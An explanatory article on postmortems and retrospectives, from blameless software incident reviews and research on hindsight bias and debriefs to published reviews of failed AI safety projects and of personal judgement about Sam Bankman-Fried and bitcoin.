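# Postmortems and retrospectives in the rationalist and AI safety communities

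## What a postmortem is and where the practice comes from

A postmortem is a written account of a failure or incident that covers what happened, why, and what should change. A retrospective reviews a finished project or period, successful or not. Software companies routinely write postmortems after outages. Members of the rationalist community, who gather mainly on the forum LessWrong to discuss how to reason and decide better, also write them. So do people in two overlapping communities: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI. These groups cover a wider range of subjects, including charities and startups that closed and forecasts that came due. Authors usually review their own decisions.

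A postmortem is useful if it finds the real causes of a failure and somebody then acts on them. Software engineers have developed procedures for both.

### The blameless postmortem

In a blameless postmortem, people look for the conditions that led to a mistake, and nobody is punished for reporting it. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running reliable services, traces the idea to health care and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. John Allspaw argued for using it in software in 2012 on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and later reposted the piece on a personal site as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

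Allspaw starts from the usual remedies for a careless engineer, which are to fire them, keep them away from anything dangerous, or send them for more training. These rest on what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the assumption that getting rid of bad people gets rid of errors. Allspaw argues that the fear meant to make people careful leads them to withhold information. When a company punishes, shames or retrains an engineer who contributed to an outage, engineers come to trust managers less and start leaving out details of what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work is really done, and other engineers know less about the weak spots they may run into. Errors become more likely, nobody can find the conditions that produce them, and the cycle repeats.

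On this account, punishment destroys evidence. The engineer closest to a failure can report what they did and when, what effects they observed, what they expected and what they assumed, most of which nobody else can supply. Above all, Allspaw wants to know why the action made sense to the engineer at the time, since they would not have taken it otherwise. Allspaw borrows two terms from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a "first story", human error is the cause and the remedy is for people to be more careful. In a "second story", the error is an effect of deeper weaknesses in the organisation, which the investigation then tries to find.

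Allspaw says that whether this lets engineers off the hook depends on what the phrase means. They aren't punished, but they still owe the company a full account. They also help choose the fixes, because they know more about the error than anyone else, and they teach their colleagues how to avoid it. In Allspaw's experience, engineers who feel safe are keen to do all this.

This argument rests on incentives and one practitioner's experience, with no before-and-after figures on outages. It is also weakened by a claim Allspaw quotes from another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, who holds that accidents happen not because people gamble and lose, but because someone believes that the bad outcome is impossible, has no connection with what they are doing, or is a risk worth taking for the result they want. Acting on the last of these beliefs is a gamble. An engineer who weighed a risk badly made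 a poor decision, whatever the state of the system around them, and a review that looks only at the system could miss it.

### Google's procedure

After a significant incident that surprised them, Etsy employees meet to build a timeline, draw lessons and recommend changes, according to the company's *Blameless problem solving*. Google has a more formal process, in which teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Common triggers are user-visible downtime beyond some threshold, any data loss, an on-call engineer having to step in (for instance, to roll back a release), a fix that took too long, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the problem manually. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a postmortem. These criteria take much of the choice away from the people who made the mistake, who might prefer not to write about it.

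The document has to cover the incident and its impact, what people did to contain or resolve it, the root causes, and the follow-up actions. In Google's view, an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed". A group of senior engineers reads the draft to check whether the team kept the key data and assessed the impact completely, whether the root cause goes deep enough, and whether the fixes have the right priority. The draft then goes to a wider audience, typically the larger engineering team.

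A second Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, covers follow-up in more detail. An action item is a specific change that follows from a postmortem and has a named owner. At Google it also has a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify, such as a new alert that fires when more than a certain share of machines goes out of service. Engineers file action items in the company's ordinary bug tracker, where others can see which are still open. Google warns that without formal tracking, people often forget action items, and more outages follow. The chapter also advises against rewarding engineers for writing postmortems without also rewarding them for closing the action items.

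The same chapter compares a bad and a good postmortem of a real outage at Google. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, the automation failed partway, and they ran it again. On the second run the list of machines to erase was empty, and because of a bug the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it wiped the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, though reinstalling the machines took two days. The bad postmortem holds a single engineer responsible, came out four months late and proposes making humans less error-prone. The good one came out within a week, blames nobody and proposes, among other things, that no single operation should be able to affect servers across certain boundaries.

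Three years later a similar fault took machines of the same type out of service. Google says the action items from the first outage had "dramatically reduced" how far the second one spread. This is the best evidence in either chapter that the procedure works. Google also credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages overall, but gives no numbers.

Jeff Kaufman's *Wolf Incident Postmortem* (2023) shows the format in miniature. Kaufman, a regular author on LessWrong, retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf as an incident report. The impact is the loss of one sentinel, with no harm to the flock. The trigger is a single word, "Wolf". Under root causes Kaufman lists a sentinel who went on duty too early, with incomplete training and too monotonous a task, and who therefore raised too many false alarms. The people on call had stopped responding to them. The timeline has one false alarm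 on March 3 and another on March 4, then three pages between 17:03 and 17:04 on March 5, the last of them "real wolf". Nobody went to look until 19:05, twenty minutes after the sentinel had failed to report at the end of the shift. A section on luck notes that there was only one wolf. The follow-up comes as a table, paraphrased here, in which P0 marks the most urgent items:

| What to do | Purpose | Priority | State |
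|---|---|---|---|
| Round up the sheep | Limit the damage | P0 | Done |
| Put a new sentinel on duty | Limit the damage | P0 | Done |
| Rewrite the instructions for answering a wolf alarm | Stop a repeat | P1 | Done |
| Bring the other sentinels up to date | Stop a repeat | P2 | Done |
| Change how sentinels are trained | Stop a repeat | P2 | Done |
| Look into giving sentinels flutes or slings | Stop a repeat | P2 | Under way |

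The moral of the fable is a warning against lying, which can no longer help the boy. Kaufman's version is a joke, but it leads to changes in training, instructions and equipment that might save the next boy. It falls short of Google's standard in one respect, since none of the action items has an owner.

### The LessWrong tag

Kaufman's post has a tag on LessWrong that groups it with other posts on the same subject. Most of those posts don't resemble incident reports. They include a teacher's account of seven years of using flashcard software in the classroom, a ten-year retrospective on antidepressants, reviews of winter solstice gatherings, and a scoring of Covid-19 predictions from April 2020. One of the few that do resemble incident reports covers an outage of LessWrong itself in March 2012.

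LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* defines the genre as a reflection on past actions, covering "what went well, what didn't, and the cause of any failures". The purpose is to improve the author's rationality. Authors grade both their direct decisions and the procedure they used to make them, as distinct from the outcomes. They ask whether they could have done better by reasoning better with the information they had, which, according to the definition, is often the case. The definition also calls sharing these accounts a service to others, who can learn from them.

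The page distinguishes postmortems from posts tagged "Updated Beliefs", which explain how and why the author's beliefs about the world in general have changed. A postmortem reports actions and outcomes and evaluates the thinking behind them. A post correcting six misconceptions about economics therefore goes under "Updated Beliefs", while the account of how the web platform Arbital failed is a postmortem. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, has a nearly identical definition, but adds that a retrospective may consider whether and how to run similar projects in future.

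The tag began as a list kept by one of LessWrong's developers. In November 2019, the founder of RAISE, a failed project to build an online course in AI safety, published a *RAISE post-mortem* on the site. The developer praised it in the comments and mentioned keeping a list of such posts. When another reader asked to see the list, the developer explained that it was really a sample tag, made to test a tagging feature that was still months from release.

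Neither the definition nor the developer's comments mention Etsy, Google or software incidents. Kaufman clearly borrowed the engineers' format, but there is no similar evidence that the tag came from it. LessWrong users were already putting "post mortem" in their titles in 2011, so the tag may resemble the engineers' format only because both use a common word.

Google's engineers assume that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had and ask what was wrong with the system, while LessWrong writers ask whether they themselves acted reasonably on what they knew. Asking this can reveal a badly judged risk that a blameless review might miss. But nobody has to write the post, and the definition doesn't include action items, owners or tracking. Readers may dispute the diagnosis in the comments, but no senior colleague has to approve it. Allspaw's engineers could speak freely because their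 employer had agreed not to punish them. Nobody can promise that to someone writing on a public forum, whose readers may include future employers and funders. That writer may have the same reasons to leave things out that Allspaw saw in engineers who fear their managers.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Even an honest author has trouble answering the tag's question, because the answer depends on remembering what it was like not to know how things would end. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Subjects read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to *Hindsight bias*, an explainer on LessWrong, four groups of students each heard a different outcome of the war: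 a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. A fifth group heard no outcome. All five groups then said how probable they would have thought each outcome.

Subjects who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely, whether or not the report was true. Hearing it also changed which details in the passage they thought mattered. In two further experiments, subjects overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known without it. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", meaning that the reported outcome comes to seem inevitable. Subjects were not aware of the effect, and Fischhoff argued that this lack of awareness could seriously limit people's ability to learn from the past.

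Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 subjects and found the bias. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment replicates poorly. The bias may be weaker or less reliable than its fame suggests.

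Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles, learned how they had turned out, and rated the thinking behind them. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result should not have affected their ratings, but they rated the same decision higher when it turned out well. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, a gamble worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

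This finding has held up better. The first of the five studies had only 20 subjects, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 subjects, also found that outcomes affect how people judge the quality of a decision.

Both biases make people reviewing their own failed project more likely to blame themselves, because the warning signs look clearer than they were and a reasonable bet looks foolish. After a success, the same biases can make a reckless bet look like good judgement. Allspaw expected hindsight bias to keep distorting reviews at Etsy too, however hard people there worked against it.

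### Evidence from debriefs and after-action reviews

The closest thing to a measurement of whether such reviews help comes from research on the after-action review, or debrief, a team's structured discussion of a task it has just finished. The practice began in the US Army. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve.

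*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total sample size of 2,136. Each study measured performance before and after a debrief, and some also had a comparison group that had no debrief. The average effect was d = 0.67, meaning that debriefing raised performance by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The effect was similar for teams (0.66) and individuals (0.71). Excluding three unusually large results lowered the average to 0.54.

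Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translate 0.67 into a 25% improvement. Other writers often repeat that number, which is easy to misread as 25% more output. The percentages in the paper match percentile gains on a normal curve. An average team that improves by 0.67 standard deviations moves from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, a gain of about 25 places in a ranking of 100 teams.

Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real settings showed a somewhat smaller effect, 0.56. Studies using subjective ratings found much larger gains (1.07) than those using objective measures (0.58). Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, so Tannenbaum and Cerasoli advise care in drawing causal conclusions.

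*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect (d = 0.79). Keiser and Arthur also counted outcomes such as participants' attitudes and knowledge, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

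The two analyses also differ on how to run a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews worked best when the team led its own. They also found a consistent benefit from objective records of the event, such as video, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no benefit.

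Newer work has not replaced these estimates. Yin, Chi and colleagues' *The relationship between team reflexivity and team resources development, team resources utilization* (2024) reports at least moderate correlations between a team's habit of reflecting on its work and its performance, creativity and innovation. These correlations don't show whether reflection makes teams better or better teams find more time to reflect. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covers 91 studies but is about the use of technology in reviews.

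All of this research concerns people who talked through a specific task, usually with teammates or a facilitator. The average debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's sample lasted 18 minutes, and teams had about five members. A public essay about a two-year project is a different activity. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a debrief excluded solitary reflection, such as keeping a diary. A review by one person counted only if it used at least one outside source of information, such as an observer or a recording. A LessWrong author who checks a draft with former colleagues, or against forecasts written down at the time, comes closer to what these studies tested than one who works from memory alone.

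## Reviews of AI safety projects by the people who ran them

### Arbital

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult ideas and, later, for debating them. Alexei, the programmer who founded the company, published the *Arbital postmortem* on LessWrong in January 2018, while he was closing Arbital down. Most of the events were more than a year old by then, and Alexei warns readers that the dates are fuzzy. Eric Rogstad, Stephanie Zolayvar and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had all worked on the project, checked the draft. Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, had the idea for Arbital.

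The post is arranged in chronological chapters, with paragraphs marked "Reflection" in which Alexei gives their view as of 2018. Separating these from what the team thought in 2015 offers some protection against hindsight bias. A few of the reflections defend decisions that did not work out. For example, Alexei still approves of taking on projects from people who are good at choosing them, but would now work much harder to understand the plan first.

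Yudkowsky proposed Arbital in 2014. Alexei looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found a "huge graveyard" of them, and declined. He came back to the idea in January 2015, after failing to find a better one for a startup. He reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record and that at worst they would build a tool for Yudkowsky alone. Yudkowsky designed the product and Alexei wrote the code. They planned to solve explanations first, then debate, notifications, rating content and rating users. Yudkowsky's description of the whole product was 55 pages long.

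For the first year, Arbital had one serious user. Alexei wanted to build something small and learn from the people who tried it, while Yudkowsky thought users couldn't give meaningful feedback on a product they hadn't yet seen. At the end of 2015, the founders opened a test version to MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, but nobody else there used it for many months.

Rogstad and Zolayvar joined in 2016, and the team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. Nearly everyone they asked liked the idea, but Alexei took some time to realize that these people wanted to read explanations and almost none of them would write any. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August about nine investors put in $300,000, again mostly because of Yudkowsky.

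Around the same time, the team decided things were going badly, took control of the product from Yudkowsky, and began building a discussion site where readers could attach probabilities to claims. Early in 2017, Alexei burned out. Rogstad and Zolayvar left after a disagreement over direction. Alexei worked on a blogging network for mathematicians for the rest of the year, then burned out again and stopped.

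Alexei's main conclusion is that the team should have sought users much earlier, starting with bloggers who could bring their own readers. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or liked doing it. Alexei also regrets building features that only Yudkowsky understood, and advises anyone running a project to "never ever do anything that doesn't make sense to you".

Readers thought the mistake would have been easier to avoid than Alexei suggested. A commenter with startup experience pointed out that the plan assumed people would write for free, which the team could have tested by asking some of them to write before building any software. A hand-coded web page, perhaps a week's work, would have tested whether people liked the reading experience. The same commenter could find no business plan. Alexei replied that the team had meant to make a lot of money, but that there were too many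 steps between the product and any income.

Yudkowsky answered that the design included incentives for writers, but the project ran out of time before anyone built them, and the versions that existed were never going to attract many users. One reader concluded that nobody had really tried Arbital. That is partly fair, since an unfinished design can fail for reasons that the missing parts would have fixed. But it also makes the idea almost impossible to test, because only the failure of the finished product would count against it, and Alexei thought finishing it would have taken a long while.

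The most informative comment came from someone the team had asked to write about mathematics in 2016. This person happily answered questions on Math StackExchange, where the person asking would thank them, but writing for Arbital seemed to mean picking a topic and explaining it to nobody in particular, for no credit. They hadn't told the team this, partly because they felt some pressure to sound enthusiastic. Asking people for a finished page would have tested demand better than asking whether they would write, since many might have said yes out of politeness.

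### RAISE

The founder of RAISE wanted volunteers to create an online course, with diplomas, for people who hoped to do AI safety research and couldn't find good training. According to the *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 volunteers signed up, but most didn't show up consistently, and the founder gradually switched to paying people. Funding covered about one full-time worker at a low wage, and RAISE never had more than two months of money in hand. Fundraising took so much time that the founder could review little of the course. After about a year, the team moved into the EA Hotel, which gave free room and board to people working on such projects. The team grew to the equivalent of four full-time staff and soon had a first version of the course.

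An AI safety research organisation, which asked the founder not to name it, then ended its experimental support for RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism, turned down an application. When the founder asked what version of RAISE they would fund, the funders said roughly that they agreed with the aim but didn't think the core product was coming together. Out of money and tired, the founder quit after about two years' work.

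The founder addresses the lessons to their former self. They advise against relying on volunteers and recommend starting with "capital", meaning contacts, expertise, experience, savings and some proof of ability. They also recommend arranging funding so that there are long periods without worrying about it, and talking to insiders early, since an hour of an insider's time can redirect a hundred hours of work.

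These lessons are mostly about resources. When a reader asked why the project had seemed a good idea, the founder revealed more about how they had decided to start it than they had in the post. They had badly underestimated the work of making a course, having once assisted a professor who planned one the day before it began. They had also visited Berkeley when people there were talking about a new prediction that the singularity was only 15 years away, and felt they had to do something at once.

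In November 2021 the founder added a note at the top of the 2019 post, saying that a new course, Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed. The main difference was that its organisers were using existing materials instead of writing their own, which made the job "orders of magnitude easier". The founder was surprised that this mattered more than money, seniority or time, and "honestly perplexed" that neither they nor anyone around them had thought of using existing materials. If the note is right, much of the 2019 post is advice on how to carry out an unnecessary plan.

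The comparison isn't perfect, because the later course had barely started and its organisers may have had more good material to borrow. But the idea hadn't come up during two years of work, in a careful postmortem or in the friendly comments, and the founder saw it only when somebody else did the same job differently.

### MATS

MATS trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors. Its latest retrospective, published in February 2025, covers a four-month extension in 2024 during which 36 scholars continued research they had begun in the main programme. The retrospective draws on a survey at the end of the extension (16 responses), surveys and interviews about five months later (18 responses), and conversations with staff.

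At the follow-up, 61% of respondents were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work. The other 17%, three people, had no job. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one who had planned to and then did. It calls the unemployment a "partial failure of our offboarding processes" and proposes regular career coaching, backup plans, and earlier attention to scholars who are likely to struggle. It also reports a smaller mistake, in which some new scholars lost several weeks because nobody introduced them to the earlier scholar whose research they were extending. The proposals are closer to action items than anything in Alexei's post, though MATS names no owners or deadlines.

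The numbers are weak because only half the cohort answered the follow-up, and MATS acknowledges that they may not represent the rest. The retrospective is also inconsistent about publications. According to the summary, three quarters of scholars published something and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort. A later section gives the share of the whole cohort with accepted work as 57%.

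There is better evidence that MATS acts on what it learns. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists four main changes since the previous cohort, including a cut in the scholars' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. An unsigned MATS analysis of five cohorts (2026) recommends dropping or playing down a coding test. In three cohorts, the test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of scholars' work. Mentors rate only the people who got in, so the comparison leaves out most of the low scorers, which could hide a real relationship. Even so, MATS is checking whether its selection test works, which a founder with one failed project can't do.

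A continuing programme also has to recruit, which gives it a reason to present itself well. In a post inviting applications for summer 2026, MATS says about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. According to another part of the unsigned analysis, on a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, the most engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply, so MATS should treat the results as an upper bound. If the 80% comes from surveys of this kind, it should be treated as an upper bound too. But MATS has also published some awkward results. Its 2024 study of alumni lists three who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them training models at Anthropic, and MATS added a correction explaining why an earlier version had listed five.

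### Coordinal and the Center for AI Policy

The founder of Coordinal came out of MATS in 2024 and wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, such as repeating a published result with one change, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report with a record of what they had done. The founder worked on this for about 18 months and in 2026 published an account of Coordinal's closure.

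Much of the first half of 2025 went on grant applications, none of which succeeded. In April a funder who had earlier turned the project down agreed to invest $125,000. The founder split with one cofounder in October, started working with a second in November, and split with that one in late January 2026.

The founder then made a final push on a web app and on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR on which a reference solution scores 1. In mid-February the founder showed the app to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. On RE-Bench, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. Only three of the seven tasks came out well above the reference, so a few very high scores must have pulled up the average. Outsiders could understand these results, though, and the founder thinks they should have pursued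 them six to ten months earlier. By the time of the account, newer models matched or beat them. In April Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, turned down a budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. The founder had already decided to stop unless somebody paid for the work.

Coordinal's founder names many causes, including building the product for themselves, showing it to hardly anyone, and doing three jobs at once. AI companies kept releasing the same tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code made an early part of the system redundant. The founder also suggests that small grants can do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for the work. That is plausible, but Coordinal is an awkward example because the founder admits to being too frugal with the $125,000 early on.

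The founder lost two cofounders in four months, but says only that readers can assume the standard reasons for the splits and that both cofounders saw the account before it was published. Leaving out the details is considerate, but the splits must have mattered, and nobody else can learn from them without those details.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. In a retrospective, a former employee admits mistakes, above all hiring too quickly, but writes more about funders, arguing that they prefer research and set too high a bar for advocacy. The author estimates that under 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a 90% range of 1% to 15%. People who discussed the piece with the author before publication blamed the centre's own failings more than the author did, and the author moved somewhat towards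 their view.

Outside readers can't settle the question. The centre held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and got its edits into three draft bills, but the author says nobody really knows how much difference it made. The funders haven't published their reasons. One commenter suspected that some funders were too close to AI companies. Another pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder, had backed the centre, though that doesn't explain why the others didn't.

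### The same lessons, years apart

Alexei spent 2015 building for one user, always expecting to have something to show in a month or two. Ten years later, Coordinal's founder was holding back work that never seemed ready to show. RAISE's founder wrote in 2019 that a project needs long stretches without money worries, and in 2026 Coordinal's founder specified 6 to 12 months. Coordinal's founder had more of the "capital" that RAISE's founder had lacked, including research training, contacts and a place in a startup incubator, but still spent much of the time fundraising.

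So publishing these lessons hasn't been enough to pass them on, possibly because few people read them. On LessWrong, the Arbital post had 231 points and 110 comments, but the Center for AI Policy's had 95 points and two comments. Coordinal's account, on the EA Forum, had 19 points and no comments.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Coordinal's founder calls building for oneself a "standard mistake", and a commenter on Arbital's postmortem in 2018 described making a similar one. The commenter had meant to spend three or four months on their own software startup, had spent more than a year, and still felt a month or two from release. They thanked Alexei for the honesty and said it had encouraged them to admit this. A founder in that position already has the advice, and might benefit more from a fixed date on which a stranger will try the product.

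There are two good replies to this pessimism. First, Arbital's most thorough critic pointed out that startups usually fail, so Arbital's failure didn't prove the criticism right. Second, plenty of successful founders may also have met their users late and spent their days raising money, but they have no failure to explain. Without comparing the two groups, it is hard to tell whether these habits cause failure or are common among all startups.

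The other reply is that the archive can't show how many people its warnings helped. Someone who read about Arbital and dropped a similar plan, or asked ten people for a page of writing before building anything, has no postmortem to publish. The archive contains only founders who never saw the warnings or weren't helped by them.

Product ideas do seem to spread between projects. In a comment on the Arbital post, one of the people building the new version of LessWrong admitted having to resist copying two of Arbital's features, link previews and claims that readers vote on. Another reader promised to consider whether LessWrong could follow Alexei's suggestion and offer mathematicians a good place to blog.

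### Whether to publish a failure

Publishing a postmortem is useful even if founders don't change their ways. Donors can move money to better projects, and newcomers can learn what insiders already know from gossip. It can also help the author, because admitting a mistake is hard and therefore a credible sign of honesty. The LessWrong developer who kept the list of postmortems had opposed some of RAISE's plans, but after reading the post was "excited to see" what the founder would do next. Some organisations go further and keep a permanent public page of their mistakes, as the charity evaluator GiveWell has done since it began.

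The burden of a good postmortem falls mainly on its author, because it takes time to write and can make an honest project look worse than rivals that keep quiet. Kaufman has argued that if readers react harshly to one organisation's candour, others will notice and say less. An established figure can survive some embarrassment, but someone seeking their next grant has more to lose, especially in a field where, as Coordinal's founder puts it, there is "effectively one big funder".

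The reviews leave out some details about funders and partners, as one would expect. RAISE's founder did not name the organisation that stopped paying, and Coordinal's founder did not explain why two partnerships ended. The Center for AI Policy's former employee criticised funders as a group, but thanked the one that had supported the centre and said they had no right to tell funders how to spend their money. All of this may be ordinary courtesy. But how a given funder makes decisions and why partnerships break up are things the next founder would particularly like to know, and authors have the most reason to keep them private.

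Funders could make it easier for people to be candid about failure. In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned RAISE down, and launched a Transformative AI Fund that it describes as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so some may be the kind that Coordinal's founder thinks can keep a project alive without letting it succeed. The fund's tolerance of failure will encourage frank postmortems only if it covers people who publish one and then apply again.

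## Reviews of personal judgement and of forecasts

### Three lessons from a lost bet

People also write postmortems about their own judgement. There may be no product, budget or list of users to examine, so they have to rely mostly on memories of what they thought. It is also easy to take the wrong lesson from a bad result. Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, illustrated this in 2023 with a gambler who bets on 32 at roulette and watches the ball land on 23.

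Nobody could have known that 23 would win, though the gambler may think, "I should have bet 23". On a wheel with 37 pockets that pays 35 to 1, a one-unit bet on a single number wins 35 units one time in 37 and loses one unit the other 36 times. The average result is (35 − 36)/37, a loss of about 2.7%. The average loss is the same for every number, so a gambler who bets on 23 from now on will lose money just as fast.

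A more useful lesson is that the bet had negative expected value, which the gambler could have worked out before the spin. Soares thinks even this lesson requires "magic cognitive powers", because it doesn't explain how the gambler was supposed to notice. The best lesson is that the gambler had three chances to notice: hearing their partner try to explain expected value, feeling guilty about sneaking out of the house, and suppressing a qualm just before placing the bet. Similar moments will come, and the gambler can learn to recognise them.

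After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, one of Soares's readers suspected that most of the soul-searching in effective altruism was an attempt to feel in control. Soares guessed in reply that most people in the movement had made no important mistake. Those who blamed themselves seemed to be drawing the first lesson, or at best the second.

### Soares and Sam Bankman-Fried

FTX failed in November 2022, when it emerged that billions of dollars of its customers' money were missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Soares wrote a review of their dealings with him that month, then shelved it because so much of it relied on things said in confidence. They published a vaguer version in 2023, after a colleague argued that people should say plainly what they had known and when. There is also a dispute over whether the movement's institutions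 should do the same.

Soares met Bankman-Fried at a party sometime between 2015 and 2017, and they argued about decision theory. In early 2018 Bankman-Fried was building a trading firm, Alameda Research, which employed several of Soares's friends. Many staff soon left after a major conflict, and some told Soares they had been burned. Soares sympathised but didn't ask for details, partly because community drama usually seemed a distraction and partly because Alameda looked finished.

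In late 2020 a friend told Soares more about Bankman-Fried, in stories that suggested he was unfair, ruthless and willing to break handshake agreements. Soares urged the friend to speak publicly and offered to back them up, but the friend declined, having already told several people in the community to no effect. The friend also asked whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried had great success, and Soares guessed good. A few months later, someone else asked Soares about getting involved in Bankman-Fried's charitable work. Soares reported being "a little wary of him", because he seemed to have fewer principles than most people in the community. In 2022 Soares visited FTX's offices in the Bahamas and later enjoyed Bankman-Fried's company at a group house in Washington.

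Soares traces the main error to misunderstanding the friend's question. The friend was warning that Bankman-Fried did harm in pursuit of his goals, but Soares heard a claim that the goals themselves were bad. Soares weighed that claim against signs that Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to do good, and ended up unsure. When Bankman-Fried grew rich and started funding work on preventing pandemics, this seemed to count in his favour. But a sincere altruist can use harmful methods, and such methods might also explain how he got so rich so quickly. If Soares had looked for one explanation that fitted all the evidence, they might have suspected that the money was ill-gotten.

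Soares compares this to having 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west. Each bit doubles the odds, so subtracting leaves odds of two to one in favour of the east. That is correct only if there are no other possibilities. The observations that gave 14 bits for the west were 16,384 times less likely if Mars was in the east than if it was in the west. The whole record is therefore very unlikely if Mars is in the east, and even less likely if it is in the west. If Mars moves, neither set of observations is surprising. Someone who had given that idea one chance in a thousand should now consider it more likely than either of the others.

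Soares also remembers small discomforts, such as flinching at calling Bankman-Fried a "friend". They came from knowing that Bankman-Fried had hurt people Soares cared about and that Soares had never done anything about it, and had nothing to do with fraud. In Soares's experience, big mistakes usually begin with a faint unease like this that someone keeps ignoring.

Hindsight bias would produce memories of unease like these, but Soares can check them against a conversation from a few days before the collapse. A cryptocurrency trader asked whether Bankman-Fried had stolen his customers' money. Soares said Bankman-Fried was often unpleasant and had skirted regulations, but "I'd be preeeettty surprised if he didn't have the customer money". Soares thinks that without that conversation, they might now remember having been much more suspicious. The conversation and the chat log from 2021 show that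 Soares distrusted Bankman-Fried's character but did not suspect theft.

Flinches may still be poor warnings. Soares went back over these because the acquaintance turned out to be a fraud, and people don't count the flinches they have about those who turn out to be harmless. The friends' stories were much better evidence, so Soares's most practical resolution is to ask friends more about their bad experiences, in confidence if necessary. Soares admits to having learned this lesson in mid-2018 and then failing to apply it in 2020. The review has no action item to prevent the same failure from happening again, and Soares is relying on having written the mistake down and thought about it.

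Soares claims only that a better performance might have led to a public account of Alameda's early days, which might have kept the movement further from Bankman-Fried and left him with somewhat fewer victims.

### The bitcoin LessWrong didn't buy

Years before FTX failed, two people Soares knows agreed that effective altruists were too exposed to cryptocurrency and that at most one of the two should own any. The one who owned none is now considerably less wealthy. A rule that would have protected people from FTX would also have kept them out of one of the best investments of the century.

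Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written for LessWrong, reviewed that second kind of failure in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). LessWrong users began discussing bitcoin in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. The writer Gwern thought a bitcoin might someday be worth more than $10,000, and quoted another blogger's advice to buy a few coins, but no more than ten. By 2018, ten coins were worth $116,000. Alexander gives the community a C and himself an F. In a survey of his readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made at least $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Among all readers, 9% had made at least $1,000. Alexander gives no figure for people who lost money.

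Regretting not buying bitcoin differs from regretting not betting on 23 at roulette, because people on LessWrong had argued for buying bitcoin before the price rose. A commenter on the autopsy recalled Gwern estimating a 0.05% chance that bitcoin would reach $10,000. On those numbers, a coin that cost 91 cents was worth $5 on average, so buying one had a positive expected value, unlike a roulette bet.

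It was also a very small bet. Ten coins cost about $9 and had an expected value of $50, so the expected gain was about $41. Alexander looked up how to buy some, found "a bunch of technical stuff that seemed like a lot of work", and gave up. If the work would have taken an evening, $41 was a poor return for it. The buyer would also have had to keep the coins for years without selling them or having them stolen. Not buying in 2011 was therefore a clear mistake only for someone who thought success much more likely than Gwern did, or who was ready to buy far more than ten coins.

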